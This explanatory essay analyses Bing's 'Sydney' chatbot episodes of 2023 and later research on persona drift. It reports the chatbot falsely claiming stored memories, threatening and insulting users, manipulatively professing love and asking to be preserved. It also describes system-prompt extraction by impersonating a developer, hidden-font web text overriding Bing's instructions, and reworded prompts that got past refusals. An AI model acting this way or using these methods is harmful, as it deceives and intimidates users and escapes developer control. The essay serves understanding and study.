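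Roose kept pressing, "as a friend", and Bing called him manipulative and told him to go away. He apologised and asked it to forgive him, and Bing did so in its next reply. Whatever produced the hostility, it was not a mood that needed time to pass. An apology was enough to end it, because in the text that such models learn from, a sincere apology is usually followed by acceptance. The quarrel and the reconciliation both stayed in the context, however.

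Roose then asked Bing about the people who had built it. Bing first wrote that it had no direct contact with them, then described an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, with surnames and funny stories about each. (Computer scientists habitually use these first names in worked examples.) Roose could not find these people on the companies' websites, and Bing said that the names were aliases. Roose called that unfair and suggested that Bing's makers feared it would become too powerful and betray them. Bing repeated this almost word for word and added that they didn't love it enough.

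A few messages later Bing ended a reply with three questions, "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" Roose said he trusted and liked it. Bing called him one of its favourite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret. He asked for one it had never told anyone. By now the context read like a conversation between two friends who had quarrelled and made up, agreed that powerful people were treating one of them badly, and just said how much they liked each other. The obvious secret to confess was the name Sydney, which Roose had supplied in his third message. Bing confessed that it was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

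Roose had not asked for love, and Sydney's confession could have stopped at its name. McGregor overstates the case in writing that a chatbot always picks the likeliest continuation. Chance plays a part, and the same 44 messages might have ended differently. McGregor also claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every reply in the transcript. That is hard to dispute, mainly because "the statistics of human speech" could cover anything. But in Roose's case, the earlier messages alone explain most of what Sydney wrote.

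### Why it kept returning to love

Roose spent much of the second hour trying to steer the conversation away from love. Eight of his 14 messages after Sydney's declaration still mentioned it, if only to object, and each of these added more text about love to the context. He asked why Sydney loved him, whether it loved other people, and whether it was "love-bombing" him, and he told it that he and his spouse loved each other.

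This is only part of the explanation, because Roose also tried real changes of subject. He asked about science-fiction films and about programming languages, and both answers turned back to love. There the chatbot was continuing its own replies, not mirroring him. Those replies were several times longer than his messages and so made up most of the conversation. Of the 15 replies from the declaration to the answer about programming languages, 14 end with the same three questions about believing, trusting and liking. People don't talk like that, but it is what one would expect from a program that extends a text in which the pattern has already appeared a dozen times.

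McGregor adds that the software had probably begun to drop text because the conversation was so long. Roose told The Ringer that it ran to ten thousand words, or roughly 13,000 tokens. If the software dropped the oldest messages first, the chatbot was responding to the talk of shadow selves and love without the earlier part of the conversation, in which it had sounded calm and content with its rules.

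Near the end of the conversation, Roose asked Sydney to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. It wrote a long, dull but serviceable guide to rakes. After two more messages, it was again telling him that it wanted to love him and be loved. Roose says he could have closed the window. The next chat would then have begun without this history.

Sydney said it loved Roose partly because he was "the first person who ever talked to me", but twelve messages earlier it had described laughing with Alice over a failed birthday cake. A system with a record of past conversations could make this mistake, but a system that has no record and writes whatever past suits the scene would be expected to contradict itself like this.

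Some people blame Roose, with some justification. In *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed his account "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". Roose's messages explain the direction the conversation took better than they explain why the chatbot went along so readily. Another model might have answered the question about a secret with a joke. Sydney's willingness to play a lovesick machine was a disposition that came from its training or from Microsoft's instructions, which asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging".

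### The conversations Bing thought it had lost

Yaosio's exchange is far shorter. Know Your Meme's *Bing Chat / Hi Sydney* preserves the text of both screenshots, which show five messages from the user.

Yaosio asked whether Bing remembered their previous session. Bing said it did and added, "I store all the conversations I have with my users in my memory." This was false, since a new session did not receive the text of earlier ones. Bing offered to recall the conversation. When yaosio accepted, Bing wrote "Here is the conversation:" with nothing after it, and yaosio pointed out that the conversation was missing.

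The next reply had to fit two things already in the context: that Bing stored every conversation and that this one was missing. A memory fault would reconcile them, and Bing wrote that it must have "lost some of the conversations I have stored in my memory". It begged yaosio to remind it what they had talked about. Yaosio then asked how it felt about being unable to remember, which assumed that it felt something. Bing wrote that it felt sad and scared, and gave a long list of reasons in sentences that all began the same way. In the last message shown, yaosio told it that it was designed not to remember anything between sessions. Bing wrote, "I see. That's how I was designed," and asked why.

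Within five messages, Bing said that it kept every conversation, that it had lost some of them, and that it could not keep any. It looked nothing up for these answers and generated each one as a continuation of the text in its context at the time. The third answer was true, but Bing gave it only because yaosio had just typed it.

The distress has the same origin as the false claim and depends on it. Bing wrote that it was sad because it had lost stored conversations, but it had never stored any. No transcript could settle whether the system felt anything while it produced the words, but they did not describe something that had happened to it. If yaosio had asked how it felt to remember everything that anyone had ever told it, Bing could probably have written something sad about that too.

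Yaosio captioned the screenshots as putting Bing "into a depressive state" by telling it that it couldn't remember. News outlets mostly kept this version. Pringle, writing in *Fortune* and drawing on *The Independent*, described a bot in "emotional turmoil". In her account, the user pointed out that Bing's programming deletes chats once they finish, and Bing responded that this made it sad and scared. She left out Bing's claim to store everything and the question about how it felt. Without those details, the distress looks like a spontaneous reaction to bad news. eTeknix's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT Powered Bing AI is Having a Meltdown* stated outright that the deletion of earlier conversations "caused the AI to be concerned about its memories".

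"Deletes" is misleading here because it suggests that the chatbot had memories until somebody took them away. Microsoft may well have kept records of the chats, but the chatbot did not receive them in a new chat.

Other outlets did better. TechRadar's *Bing users have already broken its new ChatGPT brain* also used psychological language, describing a "crisis of self-confidence", but it explained that the trouble began when Bing was asked to recall a conversation and couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Bing's AI-Powered Chatbot Sounds Like It Needs Human-Powered Therapy* reported that Bing first tried to produce a log of the earlier chat, so an attentive reader could see that it had claimed to have one. IFLScience put "depressed" in quotation marks, a simple change that mostly corrects the mistake, and wrote that the bot *acts* that way.

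Another Reddit user, mirobin, had an experience that looked even more like learning. When mirobin asked Bing to read an article about how people had tricked it into revealing its instructions, it became hostile and ended the chat. After about an hour of further attempts, it read the article and discussed it calmly. mirobin explained that they had kept restarting sessions, and had used what they learned from Bing's reactions to revise the opening message. Bing itself retained nothing from the earlier sessions, so the final version of the message warned it that it had reacted badly to the topic before and asked it not to do so again.

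### Moods, tiredness and learning in the headlines

A model with frozen weights can behave more strangely as a conversation grows, but it can't carry that behaviour into someone else's conversation or get tired. Readers can check many reports from that week against these facts, although the reports' wording often makes this hard.

The best-known headline is from Prakash (2023), *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, which continues "because the A.I. bot gets emotional if it works for too long". Taken literally, this is wrong. Bing was working for testers in 169 countries, so if work made it emotional, it would soon have been emotional with everyone, including people who had just opened a chat. The length that mattered was the length of one conversation. Prakash's text is more accurate when it says that Bing can get "a bit testy" if you talk to it for long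 enough. The difference matters in practice because the remedy was a new chat, not a rest for Bing. Even in the old chat, Roose got his guide to rakes after nearly two hours.

Fortune (2023) reported on 17 February that the app "swung" from cordial to mistrustful to loving during Roose's two-hour chat, which fairly describes one transcript. Another *Fortune* article from the same day (Fortune, 2023) recalled that Bing had been scolding testers about the date earlier in the week, and reported that it "has swung to continually professing adoration for its users". This mistakes separate conversations with different people for one character's changing moods, and the only evidence for the adoration was Roose's chat. Microsoft did tell Prakash that it had updated the service several times, so Bing's behaviour might really have differed between Sunday and Tuesday, but the article doesn't rely on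 that.

WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* is also mistaken about how the chatbot learns. It reasonably compares the chatbot to autocomplete, but then says that such a tool "learns from its own actions" through reinforcement learning, so that its output gets more refined the more people use it. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model in which outputs receive scores and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Conversations with Bing, however many there were, would not have refined its output until Microsoft or OpenAI decided to train on them.

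TechRadar's prediction that a "feedback loop" would make Bing more accurate is harder to judge. It fits the facts if it means that staff would read the complaints and change the product, but not if it means that Bing would improve because users pressed the dislike button. Microsoft was clearer when it told Pringle that feedback would help "so we can learn and help the models get better", since "we" refers to Microsoft's employees.

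Much of the rest is too vague to be right or wrong. Prakash wrote that users thought Bing was "getting a bit moody", which could refer to a single chat or to the whole week. Roose's fear that the technology "will learn how to influence human users" could be about the model he had talked to or about later models, which developers will indeed train. Fox News reported that the chatbot had expressed a desire to steal nuclear codes, and mentioned a paragraph later that the exchange depended on supposing Bing had a shadow self. A reader who stopped at the first paragraph would have thought the chatbot had a lasting wish, when the transcript shows it answering a hypothetical question.

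Several people described the mechanism correctly at the time. Near the end of the column that did most to spread the alarm, Roose wondered whether his questions about dark fantasies had "created a context" in which an unhinged answer was more likely. He also wrote that Sydney "emerges" in extended conversations about personal topics, which accurately describes drift. Willison (2023) quoted the writer Dan Sinker, who compared a long chat with Bing to a hall of mirrors in which you end up talking to yourself "because that's all it can remember". This is nearly right, but in Roose's case the chatbot was working mostly from its own writing, which is why it could keep talking about love while he was asking about programming languages.

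### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge* on 15 February, before Roose's column appeared. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person asking. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, similarly told Roose that the further a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Mollman (2023) repeated Scott's explanation in *Fortune*.

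Microsoft's explanation describes Roose's conversation quite well. The transcript does contain repetition, and the shadow self appears, by coincidence, in exactly the 15th message. The explanation also correctly places the cause in the text of the session, and Microsoft was already considering a tool to "refresh the context".

It fits the other cases less well. Yaosio's exchange took only five messages. The man who wanted to see *Avatar* was persistent but polite, and Bing became ruder than he ever was. Roose wasn't rude either when Bing told him to go away. In each case Bing was defending or developing something it had written itself, which "reflecting the tone" of the user does not explain.

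Microsoft also told readers that the problem took a lot of prompting and that most of them would never encounter it. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, but in a product of this size the other 10% is still a lot of conversations. Length and tone can at most explain what triggered the behaviour. People had been having long conversations with ChatGPT since the end of November, and it was not known for threatening them or proposing to them. Why this model responded to length and tone by becoming Sydney depends on its training and instructions, which the explanation doesn't cover.

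### Five turns and a "lobotomy"

Microsoft's main remedy was to limit sessions to five turns, after which the user had to start a new one with only the system prompt in its context. Roose asked to see the rules in his fifth message, so the new limit would have ended his session ten messages before he brought up the shadow self. He could have opened a new session with that topic, but the context would not have included the earlier talk about stress and sadness to build on.

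The limit would barely have affected yaosio's exchange, which fits into five turns. For conversations like that one, Microsoft needed to control what the chatbot wrote about. It changed the system prompt, instructing the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. The product also began to end conversations on certain subjects. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* describes how a Bloomberg reporter, Davey Alba, asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney. It replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and that the conversation was over. It responded in much the same way to questions about its feelings.

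Many users were furious, and some said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney. Gizmodo's headline was about Microsoft killing an "alter ego", and the article described what was left as a "neutered ghost in the machine". The reaction was understandable, because the product had become much less interesting overnight and people who had enjoyed talking to it felt that someone had tampered with a character they liked.

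But a lobotomy is a permanent operation on the brain. The nearest equivalent would be a change to the model's weights, and none of the known remedies needed one. A turn limit clears the context, a new instruction adds text to it, and a rule that closes the chat can run in ordinary software outside the model. All of these can be undone quickly, and Microsoft later undid much of what it had done, raising the limit in stages to 30 turns. People also kept finding ways to bring the persona back, which would be surprising if a change to the weights had removed it.

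Microsoft may also have retrained the model. Gizmodo wrote that the company was "training its chatbot to talk right and sit straight", and a spokesperson said that it continued to "tune our techniques". Neither statement establishes that new weights were in use that week, and outsiders had no way to check. Calling the change a "lobotomy" implies that the weights were altered, but the turn limit and a few paragraphs of instructions would explain the evidence equally well.

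The word also misrepresents what the remedies achieved, because it suggests that they removed the danger, if there was one. A model that would have declared its love in the 44th message still has that disposition when the software stops the conversation at the fifth.

### A complaint from November 2022

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, somebody using the name Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Hardly anyone noticed until February. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic found the post and passed it to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He made it the surprise ending of a timeline, Marcus's *What did they know, and when did they know it?*

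Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed out that the complaint was posted a week before ChatGPT's release, came from a user in India, and described all the behaviour that had since become famous. The chatbot argued, insisted that it was right, and kept returning to a fictional struggle between its creator and somebody called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". It also wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." This happened to be correct about the weights, but it is no better as evidence than Bing's statement to yaosio that it stored every conversation, because both were lines that suited the scene.

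The public did not get access to Sydney until February, so nothing it typed can have caused Sydney's behaviour in a conversation the previous November. This undercuts the idea that the public taught Sydney to misbehave, as people believed of Tay. In principle, the testers in India could have taught it, or the crowds in February could have made it worse, but nobody has produced evidence for either. The main reason to look for such evidence was that the bad behaviour seemed to appear just after the public arrived, and the complaint shows that it appeared earlier.

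It is also evidence against the view that Sydney was an accident of a few very long chats with journalists. Gupta was not a journalist, had no leaked system prompt to ask about and had not read any stories about Sydney, but still got the same arrogance and melodrama. When the same manner turns up with different people, in different countries and on unrelated subjects, it probably comes from the system itself.

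A single complaint is limited evidence. The only record of the exchange is what Gupta pasted into the forum, which has since gone offline, though Willison links to an archived copy. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became aggressive and swore at the chatbot, so some of its rudeness may have been the mirroring that Microsoft described. A commenter on Marcus's blog quoted a statement that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Gupta's post contradicts that, but if complaints really were so rare, most testers must have had uneventful conversations.

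The most serious doubt is whether Gupta was talking to the same model. Microsoft seemed to confirm to Futurism that it had tested the chatbot before the launch, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Sydney was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models". If the weights were the same in November and February, the model already had the disposition before the public saw the product. If they were different, two models behaved alike, most likely because Microsoft or OpenAI gave them similar instructions or similar training data. In either case, the cause lies with the developers and predates the famous conversations.

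## What outlasted the conversations with Sydney

The complaint from November 2022 suggests that the public did not create Sydney's manner. But Bing seemed to remember some of what people had done to it. In February 2023 it called a student a threat days after he published its rules, turned hostile when users showed it an article about itself, and complained to a reporter about earlier news coverage. These cases look more like memory than Roose's transcript does, because Bing was responding to events from outside the conversation.

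### The student who published the rules

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got Bing to print its system prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer, and posted it on Twitter on 9 February. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he asked Bing five days later what it knew about him. Bing listed his personal details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". He then tweeted that Sydney "found out that I tweeted her rules and is not pleased" (reproduced by My Modern Met).

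Bing searched the web before giving the reply that made it look as though it had held a grudge against Marvin von Hagen for five days. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces one version of the exchange, which begins with two lines that the software displayed while it worked, "Searching for: Marvin von Hagen" and "Searching for: Bing Chat". The reply mentions von Hagen's university, his 503 Twitter followers and his recent tweet about Bing's rules, all of which were on the web that day.

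During those five days the information was on Twitter, not in the chatbot. Bing's search engine added the post to its index, the catalogue it searches. On 14 February von Hagen typed his name into a chat. The chatbot's system prompt included an instruction to search whenever a user wanted information, so the software ran two searches and copied the results into the context. The model had no text about what he had done until then. If he had left out his name, Bing would presumably have treated him like anybody else. If a stranger had asked about von Hagen, Bing might also have described von Hagen as a threat.

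The search explains how the tweet got into the conversation, but much of the threat came from the rest of the context. Von Hagen had asked which mattered more to Bing, protecting its rules from him or not harming him, which already cast him as an attacker. The system prompt called the rules "confidential and permanent", and Bing repeated the phrase. Bing's most quoted line, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", goes on to make an exception for requests for harmful content, then closely paraphrases the system prompt's instructions for handling such requests. Bing seems to have turned a rule about refusing harmful requests into a threat.

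Several wordings of Bing's verdict on von Hagen circulated, probably because he asked more than once. He is "talented, curious and adventurous" in TIME's version, "curious and intelligent" in Willison's, and "a threat to my security and privacy" in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a reprint from the *Washington Post*. The same system prompt and similar search results would tend to produce the same verdict each time without any memory, so the agreement between the answers need not reflect a settled opinion.

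In another conversation, quoted by NDTV (2023), Bing accused von Hagen and Kevin Liu of hacking its prompt and warned of legal consequences. The quoted text has no search lines, so a web search can only be inferred. One clue is that Bing gives its codename as "Sydney 5", where the 5 looks like one of the footnote numbers that Bing attached to statements it took from the web.

During a chat with Bing, only the text in the context changed, and the next user's chat began without that text. TIME credited Bing with an ability to "update its understanding of the world in real-time", which is how the change looks to a user.

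### An article about an article about Bing

On 10 February the technology site Ars Technica reported on the leaked rules and on prompt injection, which means giving a chatbot text that overrides its instructions. This article made Bing hostile to the Reddit user mirobin, who needed an hour of restarted sessions to get a calm discussion of it. The transcript mirobin posted of the calm session includes a search line with the article's full address, so that search is documented. It is an easy inference that Bing also looked up the article in the hostile sessions, since mirobin was asking it to read the same page.

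Ars Technica confirmed the behaviour for itself and published a second article on 14 February, under a headline saying that Bing "loses its mind" when fed the first. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) gives the dates and lists a third article, published on 17 February. That article, Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, reported that Bing had called Benj Edwards, who wrote both Ars Technica articles, "the culprit and the enemy". Bing's reply summarised the second article's claims, so it presumably had the article in its context, but here too we are only inferring that it ran a search.

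An article about Bing led to an outburst, which led to another article and another outburst. Each outburst was confined to a single chat. Journalists and Reddit users continued the quarrel across chats by publishing what Bing had written and then showing it to Bing.

The Associated Press case is the least well documented. WHYY reported that Bing complained to the agency's Matt O'Brien about past coverage of its false statements, insulted his looks, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Bing could have found an article about search chatbots' errors that the agency published on 9 February. But O'Brien was also asking Bing about its past mistakes, so much of the complaint may have come from his questions. The agency's report quotes no search lines, so we can only infer that Bing searched. Bing also claimed to have evidence linking O'Brien to a murder in the 1990s, so we can't assume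 that everything it presented as a discovery came from the web.

Bing generally didn't recognise its earlier conversations when it read about them. One would expect it to if it had remembered them. In mirobin's calm session it wrote, "I do not remember having such a conversation or violating my rules." When the Associated Press asked it to comment on the insults, it replied that it didn't recall any such conversation and that the comparison with Hitler sounded unlikely. When somebody gave it the address of Willison's post, it searched for the page (the search line is visible) and said that Willison had written "a fictional story" around a made-up conversation. These denials are not strong evidence, since Bing could be wrong both when it claimed to remember something and when it denied it. But they fit a system that can only find other people's accounts of its earlier sessions.

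mirobin's session had a strange ending. Bing asked mirobin to save the chat by copying it into a file, taking a screenshot or sharing it with others, because it wanted "to preserve this version of me". A Reddit user called ThePhyseter replied that Bing was "hacking" mirobin. On this theory, Bing could not keep memories itself and was getting people to store them where it could search. The theory is ingenious and partly right, because mirobin did post the chat on the web, where Bing could in principle find it. But Bing never asked for that, and a file on mirobin's computer would have been no use to it. mirobin also seems to have just told Bing that the session would vanish, and a plea to be remembered is an obvious next line in that scene.

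### Gwern Branwen's argument

The writer Gwern Branwen worked out a similar idea that week in a comment on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI. He is the commentator who dismissed the Tay story as fake news but thought Sydney's learning was real. Most of his comment was about why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT, and Willison introduced it as speculation in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*.

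Branwen argued that search could serve as a kind of memory for Sydney, because a search engine can put text about earlier chats into the context of a new one. He called prompts "a way to fake long-term memory". Search engines once took weeks to index new pages, but by 2023 they could index social media within hours or less, so a popular tweet about Sydney might be available to Bing almost at once. Sydney's "memories" would then depend on what people had shared most.

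He inferred a feedback loop from this. People share a chatbot's strangest replies. When a later user asks Sydney about Sydney, the search returns those replies, the context fills with descriptions of an unhinged chatbot, and the model continues in the same style. People then share the new reply too.

He also predicted that future models would pick up the Sydney character, because developers train on text scraped from the web, which by then contained many articles, tweets and comments about Sydney. Microsoft could delete every mention from its own training data, but other models would still learn the character. He concluded that Sydney was now "immortal", in a passage he quotes again in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024).

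The search lines in von Hagen's and mirobin's chats support the claim about external memory. But Bing had this text only when a question happened to bring up the right page, and even then it might treat the page as fiction.

Branwen's feedback loop is still mostly conjecture. A simpler loop, in which chatbots repeated a false claim, did occur in March 2023. Willison noted that Bing was telling people that Google's chatbot Bard had been shut down. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had said so, and Bard had cited a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. Branwen's loop also requires Bing's manner to get worse. Showing that would require comparing its replies before and after the stories appeared, or with and without a search, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Branwen later added that Bing was retrieving his own comment, which makes it likely that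 writing about Sydney affected some replies, but not that it made Sydney more hostile overall. The loop also can't explain how the behaviour began, since Sydney was just as grandiose in November 2022, before there were viral stories for it to find.

### Sydney in other companies' models

Branwen's forecast about later models has the best evidence. In early August 2024 the Twitter user xlr8harder showed that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could imitate Sydney and rant about Kevin Roose. In Roose's account, quoted by Longreads, a user asked "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" and the model replied with several bitter paragraphs ending in "I hate Kevin Roose."

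Meta's model had no connection with Microsoft and came out more than a year after Sydney, so nothing in it can have come from Bing's weights. It was also a base model, meaning Meta had put it through only the first of the two phases of training. Such a model has no standard assistant manner to hide a character like Sydney, and no search tool unless somebody attaches one. The rant therefore most likely came from Meta's training data, in which Sydney's name and Roose's would often have appeared together.

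Roose wrote that chatbots had learned to associate him with Sydney's demise and that "they saw me as a threat". The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objected that the model was not judging anybody, and that "I hate that guy" is simply the most common response to Roose's name on the internet. He is right that the rant doesn't require a grudge, but his explanation is too simple, because a model's reply depends on the whole context and not only on how people usually react to a name. A model could write that Sydney hates Roose even if no human being ever had, as long as the training data included the story of how Sydney declared its love, Roose published an alarming column, and Microsoft restricted Sydney the next day. The wording of the question also helped, because "these days" implies that the speaker has a history with Roose, and Sydney is the obvious candidate.

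Branwen returned to the subject that month in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* and treated the Llama samples as the most striking support for his forecast. He also mentioned Sydney-like outbursts from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's chatbot, but called these only "possibly" downstream of Sydney. He was right to be cautious, because a model could write threatening speeches for an AI character after being trained on science fiction, as Sydney's model presumably was. Roose's name ties the Llama rant to Sydney in particular.

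He also predicted that the leading commercial models would contain strong Sydney personas that are hard to bring out, and that sceptics would say users had induced them with elaborate prompts. The sceptics would have a point, because if it takes a page of description to produce Sydney, the character may have come from the prompt rather than the model.

A very short prompt avoids this problem. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked 12 models from five companies to write animal fables with a hidden meaning, such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote with no system prompt, with Bing's original one, and with one that read only "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this produced 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts. The three-word prompt doesn't describe Sydney's character, so anything recognisably Sydney-like that it adds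 to the fables must come from the model's weights.

The paper reports that Bing's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases appears under the three-word prompt even in recent models. Its example is a fable by Claude 4.5 Sonnet in which two animals list their fears in matching short sentences. One passage is weak evidence, because chatbots write many parallel sentences whatever name they are given. The paper doesn't count how often the repetition occurs, though the fables written without a system prompt would make such a count possible.

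Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests that came with Bing's original system prompt, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude, not Sydney, before writing the fables anyway. Milička and Bednářová add that the prompt can't recreate the original Sydney even on the older OpenAI models they tried, because the versions Microsoft used are no longer available. The leaked instructions survive intact, but Sydney's behaviour also depended on model weights that outsiders don't have.

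It is less clear whether text about Sydney affects a model that nobody has asked to play Sydney. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories they are trained on, and absorb more from characters who are more similar to them. A talking search engine resembles an assistant more than most human characters do, so this is some reason for concern. The main objection is that developers shape an assistant's manner in later training, which may override whatever the model picked up from scraped text.

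### Roose's reputation, by search and by training

Roose's explanation of his bad reputation doesn't separate search from training. He wrote that for months after the Sydney story, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. Training can hardly have caused the earliest of these. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, as TIME noted at the time, and Bing's system prompt gave the same year for its model, so neither could have learned about a conversation from February 2023 in training. If those models were hostile to Roose, the hostility came from search results, from what the readers had typed, or from chance. Models trained later could have learned the story. One way to tell the difference is to switch off search and ask again in a fresh chat, because what a model learned in training will still be there.

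Roose then tried to repair his reputation, partly by adding text to his website that software could read but human visitors would not see. Such text can take effect as soon as a chatbot fetches the page, and it stops working when the owner deletes it. It gets into a model's weights only if a developer scrapes the page, keeps it in the training data and trains a new model on it. A chatbot that became friendlier to Roose within days of the edit would therefore have been responding to search results. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, described the slower route through training in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). If a model memorises a piece of text from the internet, he said, "it's memorialized in the language model". Deleting the page afterwards would not remove the text from that model.

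Cristiano Giardina had already used hidden text to influence Bing itself. His site, Bring Sydney Back, contained a message in an invisible font colour that overrode Bing's system prompt and brought out the Sydney persona. Like von Hagen's tweet, the message had to be in the context to affect Bing.

### The "return" of Sydney in Copilot

In February 2024 users shared prompts that made Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, threaten people and encourage suicide. One headline, preserved in the *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* on Branwen's website, described an alternate personality "As Godlike AGI That Demands to Be Worshipped". Many users recognised the style from a year earlier, and some wrote that Sydney had returned. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and the behaviour was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended".

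Microsoft's reply doesn't explain why Copilot could be provoked into the behaviour, though it may well be right about who provoked it. The prompts could have supplied the character, especially as users were copying them from one another. A newer model could have learned about Sydney from scraped text. Or some users could have reached the old model, which was reportedly still available through Copilot's Creative mode until Microsoft removed the switch for that mode on 6 August 2024. In that case "returned" is the wrong word, because the disposition had stayed in the weights and the new prompts only got past the restrictions.

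Even the old model may have differed slightly from the one Roose talked to. Around 1 March 2023, a Twitter user asked Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft manager working on Bing, what the new choice of modes changed. His answer included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with scores based on people's ratings. Fine-tuning and RLHF both change a model's weights, so within about two weeks of the turn limit, Microsoft was offering models with different weights.

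Users may have contributed to those weights indirectly. The Day quotes a Microsoft spokeswoman saying that feedback from thousands of people was "allowing the model to learn". But feedback could change the weights only once Microsoft or OpenAI trained on it, so von Hagen's conversation alone could not have changed the model.

### Why none of this shows that a chat changed Bing

The posts and articles from February 2023 lasted longest, and they could affect anyone whose question brought them up in a search. Later models were trained on copies, which extended their reach to everyone who used those models, though the clearest examples of Sydney in those models come from people who asked for it by name or mentioned Roose. The model behind Bing also outlasted the conversations, but it existed before them.

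If a conversation had changed Bing's weights, its effects should have shown up in other people's chats, even when Bing didn't run a search and the user didn't raise the subject. That didn't happen in any of these cases. Von Hagen gave Bing his name, and Bing searched for it. mirobin supplied the article's address, and O'Brien was asking about Bing's mistakes. The Llama rant came from another company's model. The models Parakhin described had new weights, but these came from developers' training, not from a chat in progress.

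## What experiments show about drift within one conversation

The transcripts from February 2023 suggest that Sydney's manner came mostly from the text that had built up in each conversation. Outsiders could not test this on Bing's model, but researchers have since tested the general idea on other models. They keep the weights fixed, vary only the text in the context, and measure how the replies change.

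### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. The researchers then went back to each round of the transcript and replaced the message to the French-speaking copy with a test question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. They used software to estimate how likely the answer was to be in French.

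In 200 such conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, although it had seen only the replies they produced. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted too. The cause may lie in the attention component, which gives some earlier tokens more influence than others. In one part of a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply each time the other speaker had a turn. Li and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis, because they showed only that the drop in attention and the drift happen together.

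Those models are now old, but newer ones still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each and used a clinical questionnaire to track how well each model kept up the portrayal. Repeating the full description of the character at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. An instruction naming the particular behaviours that had slipped reduced it by 87%, but nothing stopped the drift completely.

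In all these conversations, a model was losing a character someone had assigned it. With Sydney, people saw an ordinary search assistant turn into something else, so the more relevant question is whether a model also drifts from its default manner.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) treated the helpful assistant as one character among many that a model can play. They looked for this character in the model's activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the context.

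The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged its activations over the rest. Each role's average was a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. They also computed an average for the model answering as itself.

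They found that the largest differences between roles lay along a single direction. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were towards one end and roles such as bard and ghost towards the other, with the default assistant almost at the very edge. The pattern was similar in all three models they studied, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then defined the Assistant Axis, v, as a simple difference:

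v = average activation as the assistant − average activation in the other roles

The position of a reply on this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's internal calculations were when it wrote the reply.

To test whether a direction like this influences the output or is only a by-product, the researchers also pushed the activations along it. When instructed to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end of the axis, it wrote that it came from São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore affects what a model writes, at least when the push is strong enough.

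The directions that separate the roles also existed in the base version of Gemma, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The characters were therefore already available, and that training made the assistant the default. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training ties a model only loosely to the assistant role.

### Therapy and philosophy against coding and writing

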